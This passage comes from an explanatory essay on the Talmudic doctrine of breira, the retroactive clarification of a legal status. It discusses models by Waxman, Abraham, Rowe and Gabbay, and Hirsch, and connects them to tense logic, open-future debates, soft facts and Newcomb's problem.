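On the other model, the action itself brings about the result, and it has to connect with its object to do so. Waxman compares it to billiards, where the cue ball cannot move a ball that it does not touch. No particular house is yet "the house that my wife will choose", so the action has nothing to connect with. Someone who holds this model can accept that descriptions of the future make sense and still reject breira.

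Conditions avoid the problem because the object is there from the start. When a husband hands a particular wife her get on condition that she pays him, the act applies to her. The later payment must still affect the past, and Waxman suggests two ways this could work. Perhaps later events can clarify what a person intended, though they cannot change what an act applied to. Or a condition may be a side matter that does not affect the transaction itself. He admits that the details of both need more work.

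Hirsch had tested the model with a man who sells "the deeper pool" before anyone has measured his two pools. Nobody knows which pool he has sold, just as nobody knows which house the wife will choose. Waxman replied that the depths are already settled, so the sale can apply to the deeper pool even though nobody knows which one it is. The obstacle in breira is that nothing yet determines which object is meant.

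This explains the get well, since a scribe's writing is a physical act that the Torah requires to be for a particular woman. It fits the wine less naturally, because a person can designate terumah by speaking, and it is hard to say in what sense words "touch" two log in a wineskin. For speech, Waxman's model has to require a stronger kind of reference that picks out particular wine at the time of speaking.

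The two models also help explain why commentators disagreed about what happens to the wine if there is no breira. In a comment on Me'ila 22b, Rashi says the buyer may not drink because every cup might be the terumah. This fits the model in which intention is enough. The declaration can take effect on Friday, and rejecting breira means only that the later separation cannot determine which wine it affected. The Rashba says the buyer turns out to have been drinking tevel. This fits the model in which the act must apply directly to its object, because the declaration then does nothing.

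Waxman finds the intention model in Rashi and the Tosafists and the action model in Nahmanides. He adds that the Chazon Ish explicitly adopted the intention model. This may help explain why the Chazon Ish saw a condition on tithes as a form of breira, since the difference between "what" and "whether" matters less if the act does not have to reach anything.

### A formal model of the later event

*Future determination of entities in Talmudic public announcement logic* (Abraham, Belfer and colleagues, 2013) offers a mathematical model of breira. In one example, a dying man leaves everything, effective immediately, to whoever wins next week's lottery. If the future winner gave all his property to charity before the draw, a court would have to decide whether his gift included an inheritance he did not know about.

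Public announcement logic studies how new information changes what is open or known. A model contains several possible worlds (complete ways things might be) and links that show which worlds are still open. An announcement is true information that reaches everyone. It deletes the worlds that conflict with it in the ordinary version, whereas the Talmudic version deletes links and keeps the worlds. The paper describes the two methods as technically similar but not equivalent.

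A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows how this works. A man has two wives named Rachel. On Monday he orders a get for whichever of them is first out of the door on Tuesday. There are two open worlds:

- In world E, the elder Rachel leaves first and the get is for her.
- In world Y, the younger Rachel leaves first and the get is for her.

On Monday, "the get is for one of them" is true in both worlds, while "the get is for the elder" is true only in E. On Tuesday the elder leaves first, and everyone learns this. Ordinary public announcement logic would delete Y. The Talmudic version keeps Y but cuts the link to it, leaving only E open. Keeping Y may be useful because the law must also cover the women's status on Monday, when both worlds were open.

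The views on breira differ about what Tuesday's event does to Monday's get:

| View | Whom the get was for on Monday | Result if the husband gives it to the elder Rachel |
|---|---|---|
| There is breira | The elder, though nobody knew it yet | She is divorced |
| There is no breira, and the order had no effect | Nobody | She is still married |
| There is no breira, and the order left a lasting doubt | Undetermined between the two, even after Tuesday | Her divorce remains in doubt |

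The 2013 paper compares an unsettled status to a quantum superposition, a combination of several possible states, which the later clarification "collapses" into one. If a man betroths one of two sisters, the combination is of two complete arrangements, each with one wife and one sister-in-law. Abraham warns in his column against picturing this as a weak version of both outcomes. The sisters cannot both be his wife, even weakly, because the law forbids him to marry both.

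The comparison clarifies the idea of an undetermined status, but it doesn't show that the sages held that idea. Abraham himself notes that Maimonides and the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century law code, require the man to give a get to every woman he might have betrothed. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that a choice resolves the doubt.

### Are parallel histories necessary?

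The 2011 book also modeled conditions with two "parallel histories", one in which the condition is fulfilled and one in which it is not. Dov Gabbay, one of the book's four authors, and Daniel Rowe later argued in *Rethinking Talmudic Temporal Logic I* (August 2024) that these histories were unnecessary.

It describes two approaches to conditional purchases, marriages and divorces. In the first, the future event is already a fact, so the condition is fulfilled or not from the moment someone makes it, although nobody can know which until later. In the second, there is no such fact until the event happens, and the event then takes effect retroactively. Rowe and Gabbay concentrate on the first approach. They keep the earlier logical language, which can refer to moments in time, and add a function, F, that stands outside the language and permits or cancels conditional statements. With F, they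 argue, parallel histories are unnecessary, though they may still help people picture a case.

Rowe and Gabbay also argue that F handles loops better. Suppose a man gives his wife a get from now, on condition that she is still married to him in a month. If the get is valid, they are no longer married, so the condition fails and the get is void. If it is void, they are still married, so the condition is met and the get is valid. According to Rowe and Gabbay, parallel histories alone cannot fully resolve such cases, but the language with F can. F could, for example, cancel the husband's statement before the loop begins.

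This argument is about conditions and barely affects the 2013 model of breira. A function that permits or cancels a statement can settle whether a get is valid, but breira also requires settling which woman the get is for. The approach that treats future events as present facts could be extended to do this, because "the woman who will leave first" would already refer to one particular woman on Monday. That would model the view that there is breira, but not the view that the woman's identity remains undetermined.

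A companion paper, *Rethinking Talmudic Temporal Logic II*, discusses what logicians have called "Shkop logic". An earlier model represented it with two timelines, but Rowe and Gabbay propose a single logic with two dimensions of perspective. This suits Shkop's account of conditions, in which the woman who paid on Thursday was divorced on Sunday if one asks on Friday, but not if one asks on Wednesday.

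## Does breira need a settled future or power over the past?

On Abraham's account of breira, "the woman who will leave first" can describe one particular woman today. This assumes that it is already true of one woman that she will leave first, and philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether there are such truths about the future. Eli Hirsch has used the dispute over breira to examine that question. In *Book review*, which covers Hirsch's *Talmudic Philosophies*, Rothke reports that Hirsch studied under the Talmudist Aharon Kotler and struggled with breira for two years, sometimes giving up in despair.

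### The house Reuven's wife will choose

In Hirsch's example, a seller offers two houses, A and B, at the same price. Reuven pays for "the house my wife will choose next week". Suppose he pays on 3 August and she chooses A on 10 August. According to Ruben's (2019) review of *Jewish Philosophy in an Analytic Age*, Hirsch holds that whether Reuven has owned A since 3 August depends on whether his phrase already referred to a house when he paid.

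An Ockhamist, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, thinks it did. If she is going to choose A, then "she will choose A" is true on 3 August and the phrase refers to A, even if nobody knows it yet. The idea is older than Ockham. Wciórka (2018), in *Necessity and Future-Dependence*, argues that scholars in Paris around 1200 commonly held that the truth of some statements about the past depends on the future. Ockhamism is the natural philosophy for someone who accepts breira. It requires a truth about what she will choose, but it doesn't require that anything forced her choice. She could still choose B, and then the phrase would have referred to B from the start.

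For an Aristotelian, there is no truth yet about which house she will choose, so the phrase refers to nothing and Reuven has bought nothing. The view is named for Aristotle's discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents*, most scholars think he wanted to avoid fatalism by restricting bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. An Aristotelian can still say that she will either choose A or not choose A, while denying that either half of that statement is true yet. The introduction to *The Open Future* concedes that philosophers who hold this kind of view have always struggled to fit it to standard logic. Hirsch attributes the Aristotelian view to the Tosafists, as their explanation of why there is no breira.

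Rashi was also explaining why some sages say there is no breira, but Hirsch thinks he kept bivalence. On this reading, "she will choose A" is either true or false on 3 August, but it is indeterminate which. Even someone who knew everything there was to know could not say which, because the matter is unsettled in the world itself. Reuven has therefore bought one of the houses, but it is indeterminate which one. Hirsch compares this to an electron whose spin is neither definitely up nor definitely down. *Objective Muddles and Persuasive Testimony*, in the Jewish Review of Books, quotes him as writing, "There is somehow an objective muddle in the world." Ruben contrasts the indefinite facts about the future that Hirsch's Rashi accepts with the Aristotelian view that there are no such facts at all.

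### Why the doubt lasts

An open future does not by itself explain why the sale should stay in doubt after Reuven's wife has chosen A, since we could naturally say that he turned out to have bought A. Hirsch (2006), in *Rashi's View of the Open Future*, therefore attributes a further principle to Rashi, the "permanence of indeterminateness". If it is indeterminate at a given time whether a statement is true at that time, it is always indeterminate whether the statement was true at that time.

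On 3 August it is indeterminate whether "she will choose A" is true. By the principle, it remains indeterminate on 10 August, and ever afterwards, whether that statement was true on 3 August. But Reuven's phrase referred to A only if the statement was true when he paid. So it remains indeterminate whether the phrase referred to A, and whether he bought A. On 10 August it is determinate that she has chosen A, and only what was true a week earlier is in doubt. The same reasoning leads to Rashi's comment that every cup of the wine might be the terumah.

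Hirsch's defence of the principle starts from an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson argued that if every statement is either true or false (bivalence), nothing distinguishes an indeterminate matter from one that people don't know about. Hirsch answers that ignorance about last week can end, but indeterminacy about last week cannot. He accepts bivalence and isn't himself committed to an indeterminate future, but he thinks that anyone who wants to hold both views probably needs this principle.

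This explains the principle's purpose, but there may be other ways to tell indeterminacy from ignorance. The philosopher John Hawthorne mentioned Hartry Field's proposal that when someone regards a matter as indeterminate, their degrees of confidence in a statement about it and in the statement's negation do not add up to 1. Hawthorne wasn't sure that any such proposal succeeds. If one does, it would distinguish the two without making indeterminacy permanent.

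Hirsch's principle only rules out settling an indeterminate legal status retroactively. A later choice could still settle it from then on, as Abraham thinks some medieval authorities held.

### Other readings of Rashi

At the 2013 APJ symposium, Hawthorne offered his own reading of Rashi, based on Rashi's word *rauy*, which means that something is "fit" or "set" to happen. Something can be set to happen in this sense and still be prevented, as when people say that an asteroid is going to hit the earth and that somebody had better stop it. Hawthorne suggested that one house was "on the cards" in this sense on 3 August, and that Reuven bought that house. Only a prophet could have identified it. Even her choice of A does not reveal it, because B may have been on the cards until something intervened, so there is a definite fact about which house it was, but we can never know it.

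Hirsch admitted that this reading fits *rauy* better than his own. It also makes sense of Kotler's remark that prophecy could resolve the doubt, and an eminent Talmudist had once told Hirsch something very similar. But Hirsch pointed out that Reuven wants the house his wife will choose, whether or not her choice is already settled. If Reuven said so explicitly, then on Hawthorne's reading Rashi would have to call the sale void rather than merely in doubt. Yet Reuven would only be spelling out what he obviously meant, and Hirsch could not believe that Rashi and his critics had overlooked such a complication.

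Hirsch also asked why nobody discussed evidence. What is on the cards usually happens, so her choice of A is strong evidence that A was on the cards, and Talmudic law often relies on presumptions and majorities. Commentators who attributed the doubt to ignorance should at least have asked whether such evidence could resolve it. This is a good objection, though he allowed that there might be a rule against using evidence about things nobody could ever know.

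Aaron Segal, another philosopher, wondered whether Rashi was unsure if the Ockhamist or the Aristotelian was right. Hirsch replied that a sage who says there is no breira means that his opponents are wrong, not just that they might be. He also thought Rashi would accept any conclusion that follows whether Reuven bought A or B. That reasoning would fail if Reuven might have bought neither.

Chanoch Waxman doubted that Rashi had a theory of time. In three of the four comments he considered, an ordinary event creates the doubt. When two brothers inherit two fields, for example, either field could go to either brother, and rejecting breira means only that their later division cannot resolve the doubt. The comment about wine is the exception, because nothing obvious happens on Friday to create a doubt about particular cups, but Waxman thought this doubt might be a result of rejecting breira rather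 than the reason for it. He also explained Kotler's remark more simply, saying that if a prophet identified the two log on Friday, there would be no doubt in the first place. On Waxman's account, the case for Hirsch's reading depends heavily on the single comment about wine.

### The coin and the truth about last week

The other objections are to the principle itself. Goodman, in *Comments on Eli Hirsch's "Talmudic Destiny"*, writes ∆ for "it is determinate that", P for "it was once the case that", F for "it will be the case that" and ¬ for "not". If p is "Reuven's wife chooses A", his argument runs as follows:

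1. It is determinate now that she has chosen A: ∆p.
2. It was once not determinate that she would choose A: P¬∆Fp.
3. By Hirsch's principle, it is therefore not determinate now that she was going to choose A: ¬∆PFp.
4. If a conditional and its "if" part are both determinate, so is its "then" part.
5. So the conditional "if she has chosen A, then she was going to choose A" is not determinate: ¬∆(p → PFp).

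Goodman calls this startling because p → PFp seems obviously true and is an axiom of standard tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future.

He prefers a model in which many possible histories are open at first and some permanently close as time passes. A statement is determinate at a given time if it is true in every history still open then. Suppose a coin has just landed tails. Before it landed, histories in which it would land heads were still open. Those histories have now closed, so it is no longer open that the coin was going to land heads.

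In the house case, the histories in which she chooses B stop being possible on 10 August. In all those that remain, she was going to choose A, so it is now determinate that Reuven's phrase referred to A. Goodman does not draw this legal conclusion, but his model allows someone who accepts breira to draw it, while leaving the future open until she chooses.

Goodman also doubts that an open future requires indeterminacy in Hirsch's sense. For the future to be open, it may be enough that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads before the toss and a chance of either 0 or 1 afterwards. A statement about the toss could then be true in advance even though nothing had yet settled the result.

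In reply, Hirsch argued that "she was going to choose A" is ambiguous. It can mean that it was already true on 3 August that she would choose A, which Rashi, as Hirsch reads him, will not assert. It can also mean that anyone who predicted her choice has proved right, or just that 3 August was a week before she chose A. Rashi can accept these weaker claims, and Hirsch guessed that tense logic would work equally well with them.

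Jeff Russell, another participant, tried to close the gap between the weaker claims and the stronger one using the principle that something is true if and only if it is so. If the principle holds at all times, it held on 3 August. So if she was going to choose A, it was true on that day that she was going to. Now that she has chosen A, it seems right to say that she was going to. It follows that this was true on 3 August, and that Reuven's phrase referred to A.

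Hirsch replied that Rashi accepts Russell's principle at every time, but does not let anyone use it to carry later developments back in time. He relied on a distinction between hard facts, which are wholly about their own time, and soft facts, which also depend on what happens later. For example, it is a soft fact about 3 August that it was a week before she chose A. Hirsch held that such a fact can be determinate now even if it is not determinate that it was true then. An electron's spin last week is a hard fact about last week, so he thought that if the spin was indeterminate then, what it was is still indeterminate today.

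Russell then asked what would have made "she is going to choose A" true on 3 August. If it required that she was definitely going to choose A, it was odd that the same sentence should require less when someone says it today. Hirsch denied that it required this but had no alternative, saying only that anyone who takes tense to be a real feature of the world faces a similar question. This is the weakest point in his account, because it is hard to understand how a sentence can be indeterminate without knowing what would have made it true. Hirsch said that the issue depended on whether the permanence of indeterminateness is intuitively plausible.

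### The envelope

Those who accept breira face a different problem. If Reuven's wife chooses B instead, he will have owned B since 3 August, so she seems to have power over the past.

Sam Lebens raised this problem with an example in the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism discussion. Someone gives you an envelope of money and says it is yours now, as long as you hop three times later. Suppose you spend the money at noon and have until evening to hop. If you hop, you spent your own money, but if you don't, you stole it.

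Dani Rabinowitz answered that the hop only reveals who owned the money all along. Lebens found this neat but worried that it led to fatalism. If it is already true at noon that you will hop, it seems you cannot refrain. But if there is no truth about it at noon, in the evening you seem to turn an innocent act into a theft. He also thought that Rabinowitz's answer fit best with the view that the future already exists. Segal replied that most philosophers who think only the present exists also accept truths about the future, though they have to explain what makes those truths true.

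Segal thought the puzzle conflated two kinds of power over the past. Strong power is the ability to do something that would cause the past to have been different. Weak power is the ability to do something such that, if you did it, the past would have been different, whether or not your act caused the difference. If you had not hopped, your spending would have been a theft, but it doesn't follow that standing still would have caused anything to happen at noon.

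He combined this with the distinction between hard and soft facts, which Lebens illustrated with a football match. Leicester City score first against Manchester United. United's Wayne Rooney cannot undo the goal, so it is a hard fact that Leicester scored. But until the final whistle he may still be able to stop it from being the winning goal, so its being the winning goal is a soft fact.

On Segal's view, your ownership at noon is a soft fact because it partly consists in your hopping later. The hop doesn't have to cause anything at noon. Even philosophers who deny that we have any power over hard facts accept that we have weak power over soft ones, unless they are fatalists, and the envelope case requires only weak power. The same answer applies to the worry about fatalism, since it is also a soft fact about noon that you are going to hop. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a similar idea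 from the philosopher Richard Sorabji, that even if it has already been true that he will swim, he can still make it have been false.

Lebens was not entirely satisfied. Some philosophers think that if an act is a theft, it is essentially a theft, which would seem to make theft a hard fact about your spending. One could reply, though Segal does not, that theft depends on ownership, so if ownership is soft, theft must be soft too. Your recklessness in spending money that might not be yours is a hard fact, and hopping does not remove it.

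### A past intention

Lebens later conceded that the envelope was probably not a case of breira. Rabbi Ezra Bick had pointed out that it was a condition "from now", which leaves open only whether the gift is valid. Segal replied that it would still depend on breira under some commentators' tests, for example because the giver cannot fulfil the condition himself. But Segal thought breira raised a harder problem than an ordinary condition.

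Segal's example was the man with food on both sides of town. If breira works by settling the man's intention, then if the sage comes from the east on Saturday, the man intended the eastern food on Friday. But the man's intention on Friday looks like a hard fact about Friday. If nobody has power over such facts, the sage can come only from the side the man already intended. The man would have taken away the sage's freedom just by making a declaration, which Segal called bizarre. Lebens asked why such an intention could not be a soft fact too.

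Neither of them considers a simpler solution. The man's intention on Friday is to use the food on whichever side the sage comes from. He has this intention whatever the sage does, and the sage's arrival settles only which food it applies to. This fits Abraham's view that the later event marks an object.

The betrothal "if Father approves" is harder to treat this way. On Nahmanides' reading, the groom has not yet decided to marry the woman. For breira to work, his father's approval next week would have to settle whether the groom had decided by today. The betrothal is a better example of Segal's problem than the eruv because the decision itself is missing.

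### "Now" and Newcomb's boxes

Reuven's phrase contains indexicals, words such as "my" and "next week" whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. These words do not seem to cause the puzzle, because it remains if we replace the phrase with "the house that Reuven's wife chooses on 10 August", adding the year, so that it means the same whoever says it and whenever. The Ockhamist will still hold that on 3 August the phrase refers to A, and the Aristotelian that it refers to nothing. Context supplies the speaker and the date, but not her choice. "This house" is different because the speaker needs a particular house to point to, and Waxman's action model requires something closer to that.

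Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, is a better-known puzzle about a present choice and an earlier event. An extremely reliable predictor has placed $1,000 in an open box. She has also put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected you to take both. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find the million. Others would take both, because the million is already there or not, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more.

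Lebens and Segal do not discuss Newcomb's problem or give a developed decision-theoretic treatment of breira. But Segal's distinction between hard and soft facts shows how Newcomb's problem differs from the envelope case. Whether the closed box contains a million dollars is a hard fact, and on the usual description your choice is only evidence about it. Your ownership of the envelope is a soft fact, and the giver's rule makes it depend on whether you hop. If you have already spent the money and don't want to be a thief, you have a clear reason to hop, which philosophers can accept whatever their view of Newcomb's problem.

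The two cases can also occur together. Suppose a predictor puts money in the envelope only if she expects you to hop. Your hop in the evening still settles whether the envelope was yours at noon, but it cannot change whether there is money inside.
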